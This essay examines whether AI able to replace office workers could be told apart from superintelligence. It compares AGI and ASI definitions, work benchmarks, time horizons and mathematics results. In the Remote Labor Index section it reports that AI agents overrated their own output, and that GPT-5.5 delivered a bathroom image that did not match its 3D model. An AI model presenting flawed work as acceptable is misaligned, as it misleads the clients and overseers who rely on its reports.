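# Whether AI that can replace white-collar workers could be told apart from superintelligence

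## The two thresholds and what it would mean to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. Most people who write about the subject expect superintelligence to come later, if at all, but disagree about how much later.

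Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" has a settled definition. Under one popular definition, AGI exists once an organisation can hire an AI the way it hires an accountant or a programmer. Some people argue that an AI this useful would already be superintelligent in effect, because its owners would copy it, speed it up, train it on every job at once and set it to work on AI research. Others answer that matching an ordinary professional is a fairly low bar, far below matching the best experts, let alone the institutions those experts work in. Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides defining the terms differently.

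### Defining AGI by work

Work-based definitions of AGI go back at least to 1997. *AGI*, a briefing on definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes one from that year, written in the context of international security. Under that definition, AGI would be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The best-known work-based definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

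This definition doesn't specify whether an AI must outperform the median person in a job or the best one, or whether "most" of the work is measured by number of occupations, hours or wages. The charter also doesn't limit the work to what can be done at a computer. Read literally, it could exclude an AI that was better than any human at mathematics, law and programming but had no robots to control, if enough of the economy's value lies in building, nursing and driving. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) calls such gaps hidden parameters (which humans, which tasks, under what conditions of access and effort) and argues that they largely determine whether a system meets the definition. OpenAI seems to rely on the term AGI less than it once did. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive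 Sam Altman published in 2026 are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the future of AI, offered a more concrete idea, the drop-in remote worker. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a condensed version by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes these workers as autonomous agents that can use a computer, each given the context of a particular organisation, specialty and set of tasks. In this account, a firm would onboard an agent much as it briefs a new hire, by putting chosen documents into the model's context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). The documents cover only what somebody has written down, whereas a human hire also learns a great deal over the following months that nobody wrote down. How much of a job depends on that unwritten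 knowledge is an open question.

In an interview with Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* on the day the essays came out, Aschenbrenner described how the system would work day to day. Colleagues would call it on Zoom and message it on Slack. They would give it a project, and it would write a first draft, get feedback, run tests on its code and come back for more. He thought an easy transition might take "a bit of overkill" in the models' capability. Weaker models could already do useful work, but only for firms that had rebuilt their workflows around them. He expected the change to be abrupt because he thought much better models would arrive before most firms had done so.

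If firms adopt AI widely only when it fits easily into a job, the first widely adopted AI worker will be much more capable than the job requires. Aschenbrenner did expect models as smart as the smartest experts to arrive at about the same time as the drop-in worker. Because his AI office worker would already have a leading specialist's intellect, it is not very surprising that he expected something smarter than humans to follow after turning the crank "one or two more times".

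On a more modest reading, which requires no particular level of intellect, a drop-in remote worker is any AI that an employer can onboard into an existing computer-based job and that does the job with about as much context and oversight as a human hire would get. AI reaches the *worker threshold* when such workers exist for most white-collar jobs. This threshold moves somewhat because jobs change as the tools do. The *interval* is the gap, in ability and in time, between the worker threshold and superintelligence.

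### The rungs in between

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by a group at Google DeepMind, proposes grading AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A general system, meaning one that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, can be Emerging (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) or Superhuman (better than everyone).

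The word "skilled" matters there because the median accountant can prepare a company's accounts and the median adult cannot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the Competent grade. But an employer doesn't hire the median human to do the accounts, so the worker threshold sits at Competent only if the comparison is with people who do the job. METR sets its own bar higher, requiring the AI to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that run for months.

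Percentiles also distinguish less well between people near the top. In a profession of a million people, an AI at the 99th percentile still has 10,000 people ahead of it, and those 10,000 may well include nearly everyone whose work moves the field forward. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, for an AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

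### Defining superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest.

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example was an emulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
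- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that the whole vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the sense in which humans are smarter than other animals.

These forms matter to the claim that an AI able to replace office workers would already be superintelligent. Faster chips and more copies could make a competent AI worker a candidate for the speed or collective form without making any single copy smarter. But to qualify as the collective form, a fleet of AI workers would have to far outperform existing cognitive systems, including large firms and scientific communities. Quality superintelligence needs something else, presumably better models. Bostrom thought that any one of the forms could eventually develop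 the technology to create the others. That is a reason not to rely too much on the distinction, although the development could take a long time.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher and more concrete threshold. Their ASI exceeds large collectives of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture available in 2010. The system should also be at least ten times faster than the experts. At the low end, with 10,000 experts, the ASI would have to outperform 100,000 expert-years of work in a year or less.

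The comparison is with experts confined to 2010 technology because humans can do more with better tools, so a standard based simply on "humans" would rise as tools improved. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The paper also considers calling a system superintelligent once adding humans to it no longer improves the result, but rejects this partly because it might set the bar much higher still.

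A single ASI, in this paper, may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a large fleet of AI workers could count as one even if no member is a genius. The paper also says that a system performing at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between its AGI and its ASI. This is reasonable, because no human is an expert in everything, and an AI that was could combine fields in ways no single person can. So TED-AI, or something slightly below it, can count as superintelligence or fall well short, depending on how people define the term.

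| Level | Whom the system must match or beat | Where the term comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Unskilled humans | *Levels of AGI* |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | *Levels of AGI* |
| Expert AGI | 90% of skilled adults | *Levels of AGI* |
| Virtuoso AGI | 99% of skilled adults | *Levels of AGI* |
| TED-AI | The top experts, at virtually every cognitive task | AI Futures Project |
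| Superhuman | Every individual human | *Levels of AGI* |
| ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | Genewein and colleagues |

The gap between the two thresholds can be made small or large by the choice of definitions. It is small if the lower threshold is METR's expert-level worker and the upper one is the Superhuman grade, and large if the lower one is the median accountant and the upper one is the 100,000 expert-years. Either pair is defensible, but switching pairs partway through an argument is not.

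### Three questions

Even with both definitions fixed, "could the two be told apart in practice?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Could a system pass one threshold and fail the other?
- Would the interval last long enough for anyone to act in it?
- Would the visible effects differ?

Whether a system could pass one and fail the other depends on whether intelligence is the sort of thing that fits on a single line. Genewein and colleagues ground their terms in a measure that puts it on one, the Legg–Hutter score, which can be written as

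Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, and the sum runs over all tasks that a computer could pose. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect on the task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. Nobody can compute this score, and the paper uses it only to make the idea of a continuum precise. On that continuum, AGI is a lower mark and ASI a higher one, so every ASI is also an AGI, and systems between the two marks can replace workers without being superintelligent.

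However, the paper acknowledges that an actual system's abilities can be jagged, with some far above the human level and others below it. It lists results that expensive runs of frontier models had produced by 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Yet it describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI. So a system can far exceed most humans at difficult tasks and still miss the lower threshold because of what it can't do. The first system to pass that threshold will therefore already be superhuman at many things. How close that puts it to the upper threshold depends on how long the missing abilities take to arrive.

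The two thresholds could be distinct in principle and still be crossed only six weeks apart. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI research to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and in the interview he allowed a year or a couple of years for the step to AI vastly smarter than humans. Genewein and colleagues are much less definite, saying that progress may keep accelerating or may reach the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Whether the interval is long enough also depends on who has to act and what they have to do. Eighteen months might be plenty for a laboratory that wants to test a model before building the next one, but far too short for a legislature that has to draft, pass and enforce a law, or for a forty-five-year-old who has to find a different profession.

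Most people will never examine a frontier model directly. They will have to infer its abilities from prices, layoffs, products and scientific results, which could mislead them in either direction. A very large and cheap workforce of merely competent AIs might transform an economy in a way that looks like the work of something much smarter. A superintelligence might also achieve less than people expect. Genewein and colleagues stress that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that nothing guarantees it could cure ageing or restore the climate. A lack of such achievements would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence had not arrived. Some definitions avoid this problem by using the effects themselves as the test. METR mentions two of these, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP, but meeting either one would not show what kind of system was responsible.

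### The claims of September 2026

In September 2026 some people declared that AGI had arrived, and others disagreed. Such a dispute can continue even when everyone accepts the same facts about what the systems do. Aguilera Briones tested a stylised version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a scale of capabilities, a psychological test battery or the efficiency of learning new skills. One further position did not yield a yes or no. The scoring is one author's own, and nobody has independently replicated it. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may well be out of date.

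The worker threshold belongs to the economic family. For that family, Aguilera Briones held that the claim stays undecided without evidence that AI is actually substituting for labour, which no score on a set of tasks can supply.

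## From doing tasks to holding a job

An employer who replaces a person with an AI needs it to do the whole job, including the parts that aren't on any task list. Suppose a firm with 400 employees gives its payroll manager six weeks to move everyone to a new payroll system. She starts from the written procedures, then happens to learn from a supervisor that the warehouse staff get overtime under an arrangement that two people agreed in 2019 and never wrote down. She plans backwards from the first payday. In week three, a query from the tax office takes up two days, and then she has to remember where she was. She needs data from a colleague in IT who answers slowly, so she has to decide whether to wait, remind him or go to his manager. The total from the trial run is plausible but slightly lower than she expected, and when she checks, she finds that the new system has dropped eleven people.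 If the first payday still goes wrong, she has to explain it to the staff and fix it.

To replace her, a drop-in remote worker would have to do all of this with about as much supervision as she gets. Answering for the result depends only partly on ability. An employer can dismiss a negligent payroll manager and a court can hold her liable, but neither can hold a model accountable in a comparable way, so some person will probably keep the formal responsibility. The AI can still meet the worker threshold if this person supervises it roughly as a manager supervises staff. It falls short if he has to recheck every payslip, because it is then only doing tasks within a job that he still holds.

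At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why agents could beat human experts at one-shot tasks but still do worse on long, open-ended projects. She doubted that better prompts or software around the model would be enough to fix it.

### How small errors add up

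There is also a simpler reason why good task scores don't show that an AI can do a job. Suppose a project has n steps, the worker gets each one right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | under 0.01% |
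| 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

The first worker would score 95% on a test of single steps but fail nearly two out of three 20-step projects. The analyst firm Signal65 reports the same effect in a real model, which completed 98.6% of single jobs but only about 90% of five-step workflows for IT professionals. Compounding alone would have lowered the rate to 93%, and the rest of the drop came from steps in which the model had to retrieve information.

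People don't get 99.9% of their steps right either, but they manage long projects because they catch many of their mistakes in time. Suppose a worker errs on 5% of steps but catches and fixes a share c of those errors. Each step then has an effective reliability of 1 − 0.05(1 − c). If c is 80%, this comes to 99%, the same as for a worker who errs on 1% of steps and catches none of the errors. The 20-step project then succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. Catching errors only helps if the worker can still undo them. The payroll manager can correct a wrong figure in a trial run, but she can't easily recall 400 wrong salaries after the bank has paid them.

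The formula can also be too pessimistic, because real errors aren't independent. A model that does 95% of projects perfectly and gets every step wrong in the other 5% has an average reliability of 95% per step, and it also succeeds on 95% of whole projects, however long they are. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's success rate on whole projects directly, rather than calculate it from its reliability per step.

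### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on single pieces of professional work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen for their large total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product an expert made in response, such as a spreadsheet or a report. A task takes an expert about seven hours. To grade a model on a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation judged whether its product or the human one was better, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, yet the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

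The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Newer scores use a different scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* with 1866 Elo points, nine ahead of the next model. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Brand and Burnham wrote in February that this version used an AI judge and compared models only with each other, so its scores can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

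GDPval also produced some evidence on whether models notice their own errors. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work rigorously, including by looking at images of the finished files. The share of agents that inspected their output this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A paragraph of instructions could therefore correct at least some of GPT-5's failure to check its work.

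But the test omits most of what made the payroll job hard. The prompt contains the full context of the task, and the designers left out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The 2019 overtime arrangement would be in the prompt, and the model would not have to wait for a slow colleague in IT. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, performance fell.

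*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects instead. The team collected 240 projects, buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and adding some from elsewhere. Each has a written brief, the input files and the product that the professional delivered. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects.

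By the summer of 2026 the best score was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some press reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move the top score by four or five points in either direction, which is too little to explain the rise from 2.5%. Better equipment may explain part of the rise, since the newer models had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications.

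The new set-up also included a form of error recovery. The Center for AI Safety found that AI workers overrated their own output, so it added a second agent that reviews each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. This improved the results, but AI review still misses a great deal. When the Center built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people approved 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the judge approved were therefore below standard, even though it could compare them with a professional's version, which an AI worker on a real project wouldn't have. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't match its crude 3D model. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to catch this.

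Neither test includes colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates them by placing an agent in an imaginary small software firm. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later project that builds on it, the agent has working services for project management, code, chat and file storage, and language models play the other employees, whom the agent has to message to get things done. A program checks how many stages of each task the agent has completed and gives partial credit. The best agent in the original paper completed 30% of the tasks on its own but could not complete the longer, harder ones. That result is old by the standards of the field, and simulated colleagues may well be more patient and better informed than real ones.

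AI models are still far from a perfect score on newer tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading model in late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9% of them but earned 77.4% with partial credit. Compounding could produce a gap like this. If each task had three independent parts and a model succeeded at each part 77.4% of the time, it would complete all three about 46% of the time. The tasks don't have this exact structure, but the lower number matters more to an employer who needs finished work. On WorkplaceAgents, a separate test of workplace products that Snorkel AI lists, the best score was 21.2%.

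| Test | What the AI has to do | Grading | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A piece of work that takes an expert about 7 hours | Experts choose between human and AI work | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) | Brand and Burnham |
| APEX-Agents | A 2-hour task in banking, consulting or law | An AI with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) | Brand and Burnham |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project that takes 29 hours on average | People decide whether a client would accept it | 15.8% (summer 2026) | Center for AI Safety |
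| TheAgentCompany | A task in a simulated software firm | A program checks each stage | 30% (original paper) | *TheAgentCompany* |
| Agents' Last Exam | A long professional workflow | A program compares the result with a hidden reference | 45.9% (late 2026) | Snorkel AI |

The scores differ so much partly because the tests require different kinds of output. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, delivered as text or Office files. The RLI requires work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, product images and computer-aided design, where models are generally weaker. APEX-Agents, the third test that Brand and Burnham compared, includes irrelevant files with its tasks, and its creators used language models to make the tasks harder. Early RLI agents also had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed.

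A low score doesn't mean that a test is close to a real job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has the lowest score in the table, yet it excludes any project that needs direct contact with a client, and like GDPval it gives the agent all the necessary information at the start. It attributes 45.6% of failures to amateurish quality and 35.7% to incomplete products, in an analysis that seems to cover the early agents. These weaknesses are real, but some of the work tested, such as animating an advertisement, is not part of a payroll manager's job. Even an agent with a perfect score would not have been tested on most of what she did in those six weeks. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score high on such tests to change jobs in the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

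### Time horizons

METR measures progress towards longer work by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, recording which ones a model completes, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success to how long the tasks took people. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

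A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The difference matters because few employers would keep somebody who failed half of his assignments. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. In METR's first results, in 2025, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a wider gap than a constant chance of failure would produce. This suggests that length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

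METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals that a program can score. METR has also warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, or two working days. The method therefore can't yet show whether a model could run a six-week project.

It may not carry over to other kinds of work. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the RLI projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones, and if anything slightly better. Current models fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but in a few minutes they finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This is also evidence against using human hours as the number of steps in the pⁿ formula. On these projects, the kind of steps seems to matter more than their number. But the best model fails on more than four projects in five, so it may not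 yet be possible to detect an effect of length with this test.

### The jobs change too

These tests all use fixed tasks, whereas the jobs that employers offer keep changing, partly because of AI. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that this undermines any definition of AGI based on economically valuable work. When machines take over some work, it becomes less valuable, and people mostly stop doing it and find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that so few people would work in agriculture, or that some would be financial controllers and rheumatologists. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than us at work we came up with specifically in response to it.

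Something similar can happen within a few years. An AI model from late 2025 could probably have done many of the jobs posted on Upwork in 2022. But clients with small requests now tend to try a chatbot first, so many of those jobs never reach the site. The remaining postings are disproportionately jobs the chatbot couldn't handle. If people always compare AI with the current postings, it can keep improving and still look inadequate.

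The available data fit this story, though they don't prove it. The data firm Vollna counted over 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found 32% fewer writing projects and 20% fewer translation projects, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% while the whole market fell by 19.1%. The general decline could have several causes, but one would expect entry-level projects to fall faster if AI took the easiest work first. A working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA, summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), followed 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026 and found a much smaller fall in demand, about 7%, in the categories most exposed to language models.

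Upwork (2026) reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. In professional services where experts use AI, both volume and earnings rose. Upwork makes its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in the second finding. Its chief executive says in Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that clients' AI agents have been posting job ads to hire people for tasks the agents can't complete, so far without much success.

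Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark frames the economic question as a race between AI's expanding abilities and expanding human comparative advantage (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*). Togelius is in effect confident that human comparative advantage will keep up. His historical examples are less reassuring than they look, because the farm worker's grandchildren could become financial controllers without competing against threshing machines, which couldn't learn the new job. An AI that could learn new computer-based jobs as quickly as people do would compete with them for the new work too. Togelius's argument is therefore much stronger if AI needs a long period of special training for each job.

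An AI also does not have to do everything to change what people are paid for. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* compares AGI to the word processor, which took over enough of a secretary's tasks to transform the job without taking over all of them. Similarly, an AI could do enough intellectual tasks that hiring a person to do the whole bundle no longer made economic sense.

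One reply to Togelius is to freeze the list of jobs at some date, say January 2022, before ChatGPT. The worker threshold would then be a fixed target, which an AI would reach if it could do most white-collar jobs as they existed at that time. Genewein and colleagues similarly restrict their human experts to the technology of 2010.

Freezing the job titles isn't enough, since the work behind a title changes. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and noted that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found clients combining tasks in new ways. One would have to freeze the content of the jobs, which is roughly what GDPval and the RLI do. But nobody can freeze a job's colleagues, half-remembered arrangements and interruptions,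 so a frozen list tends to turn back into a list of tasks. The list also gets easier as it ages. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires a forecast-like analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which an AI with web access can now look up.

More seriously, a fixed task list stops predicting what happens to workers once their jobs change. Suppose a profession consisted of 100 equally important tasks in 2022, and AI can now do 60 of them. Workers have since dropped those 60 and taken on 60 new ones, of which AI can do 15. AI can therefore do 60% of the 2022 job and 15% of the current one. The 60% figure is a better measure of what AI can do, but the 15% figure is better for guessing whether an employer will still need the worker.

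This choice also affects how close the worker threshold is to superintelligence. If the list is frozen, an AI can pass while people are still better at many kinds of newer work, which leaves plenty of room between the threshold and superintelligence. If the list is always up to date, an AI passes only when employers have little reason to pair a person with it for most kinds of work. This is close to a test for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected. The choice matters less if AI improves much faster than employers reorganise their work, because the old and new lists would then be nearly the same when AI passed them.

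### Workplace agents and the claim of July 2026

The missing pieces discussed so far seem to be abilities of the model, but some people think the main thing missing is a connection between the model and the workplace. On 9 July 2026, the writer Daniel Miessler said he was 85% sure that AGI had arrived in the form of Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that puts its model into the office chat program Slack. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) defines AGI as an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker, so his claim is about the worker threshold.

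A company connects Claude Tag to its code, documents, data and ticketing system. Anyone in a channel can then tag it and give it work, such as reproducing a bug and proposing a fix, writing up a decision from a long discussion, or posting a sales summary every Monday. Miessler argues that the model could already do these things. The obstacle, he says, was that employers didn't know exactly what their workers did, couldn't give an AI precise instructions, and needed specialists to collect the context and set up the tools. He thinks Claude Tag removes most of that obstacle.

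His main example is an invented administrator called Chris, who has worked at his company for 13 years. A new manager asks the AI to read all of Chris's emails, documents, chat messages and meeting transcripts, work out what he does, and schedule tasks that do it better. The AI takes 37 minutes to replace him.

This is partly right, since GDPval scores rose when models had more context, so access to a firm's records should help. Records of 13 years of conversations would also contain much that never made it into a procedure manual, possibly including an overtime arrangement from 2019. But if two people made the arrangement in a corridor, the AI will find only indirect evidence of it, such as payments that don't match the rules, and may well correct them as errors. The example also treats Chris's job as the sum of what he has done so far. It doesn't show how the replacement would handle a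 request unlike any in the archive, or who would notice if a weekly report went wrong. Anthropic's own advice, as Miessler quotes it, is to brief the product like a capable new hire and then "verify the result". How much verification it needs determines whether it has replaced Chris or given his manager another task. Miessler based his judgement on the documentation and a webinar, and he gives no results from a company that replaced an employee with the product.

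OpenAI also has a workplace product, ChatGPT Work, in which customers can use GPT-6 Astra. If Miessler is right about integration, such products could bring AI across the worker threshold without any improvement in the model. Crossing it would then be weak evidence that superintelligence was near, because AI would have crossed it through better access to company records. If Cotra is right that the gap lies in memory and learning on the job, integration will take AI only part of the way, and the first system to cross the threshold will need abilities that the models of early 2026 lacked.

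## How uneven abilities delay the worker threshold

An AI can't take over a job until it is good enough at every skill the job requires. A firm can't replace its payroll manager with an AI that knows tax law better than anyone but forgets what a colleague told it a few days earlier. By the time the AI's weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than the job requires. This is one reason to expect that the first AI able to hold an ordinary office job would already be superintelligent, or close to it.

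The argument depends on AI's abilities being uneven. If AI improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it would meet most definitions of AGI at about the same time. The policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in 2026 that this used to seem possible, but that AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven that she expects big gaps between the dates when AI meets different definitions. She no longer finds "AGI" a useful term.

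### The arithmetic of the weakest skill

Write sᵢ(t) for the AI's level at skill i at time t, and b for the level that the job requires. The AI can do the job once

min sᵢ(t) ≥ b,

where the minimum runs over all the skills the job needs.

Suppose a job requires two skills, and in each the worker must handle tasks that take a skilled human 8 hours. An AI can already reliably complete 8-hour tasks in one skill but only 30-minute tasks in the other, and both lengths double every four months. The weaker skill needs four doublings, or 16 months, to reach 8 hours. By then the stronger skill has reached 128 hours.

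The two skills may improve at different speeds. Developers may work hardest on whatever limits their product, so the weak skill could double every two months. But if it is weak because it is hard to train, it could double only every eight months.

| Weak skill doubles every | AI can do the job after | Strong skill by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 32 hours |
| 4 months | 16 months | 128 hours |
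| 8 months | 32 months | 2,048 hours |

In general, suppose the strong skill starts at the bar, b, and has doubling time D, while the weak skill starts at w and has doubling time d. When the weak skill reaches the bar, the strong skill will be at (b/w)^(d/D) times the bar.

An 8-hour bar is probably too low for most jobs. The payroll project took six weeks, or about 240 hours. If the bar were 240 hours and both skills doubled every four months, the weak skill would take nearly three years to reach it. The strong skill would then be at 3,840 hours, about two working years, which is again 16 times the bar.

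These numbers are invented, and measuring skills in hours can mislead. An ordinary professional can also finish a 128-hour project, working full-time for a little over three weeks. So the example shows an AI with one skill well beyond what the job requires, but not necessarily beyond what people can do. To surpass people, the AI would have to do better work than they do, not just complete longer projects.

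The minimum also covers only the skills a particular job needs. If AI's weakest skill differed from job to job, AI would become able to do the jobs one at a time, perhaps over many years. But if AI is held back in most white-collar jobs by the same weakness, such as the memory and on-the-job learning that Cotra thought agents lacked, it could become able to do many of them within a few months.

### GPT-6 Astra's mathematics

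The clearest example of a strong skill in 2026 is mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and the hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that its successor scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra scored 98%, which would mean that it missed one of the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private.

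OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, one of its earlier models. On an older version of Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Somebody already knew the answers to all of these problems, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled. They come from a catalogue of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose ones that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human settled them. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They got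 one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none.

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. One dates from 1931, when Erdős conjectured that if all the subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. (The powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ.) Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. This is better evidence of superhuman ability than a long time horizon would be, since people had 95 years to find the same result.

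Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, whereas 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. Although one expert had picked all the problems as difficult, Astra seems to have been able to solve some and unable to solve most, rather than having a small chance at each. Including the failed attempts, the five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

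A score of 3% probably understates Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Such releases are hard to turn into a success rate. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that it had also failed to solve other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

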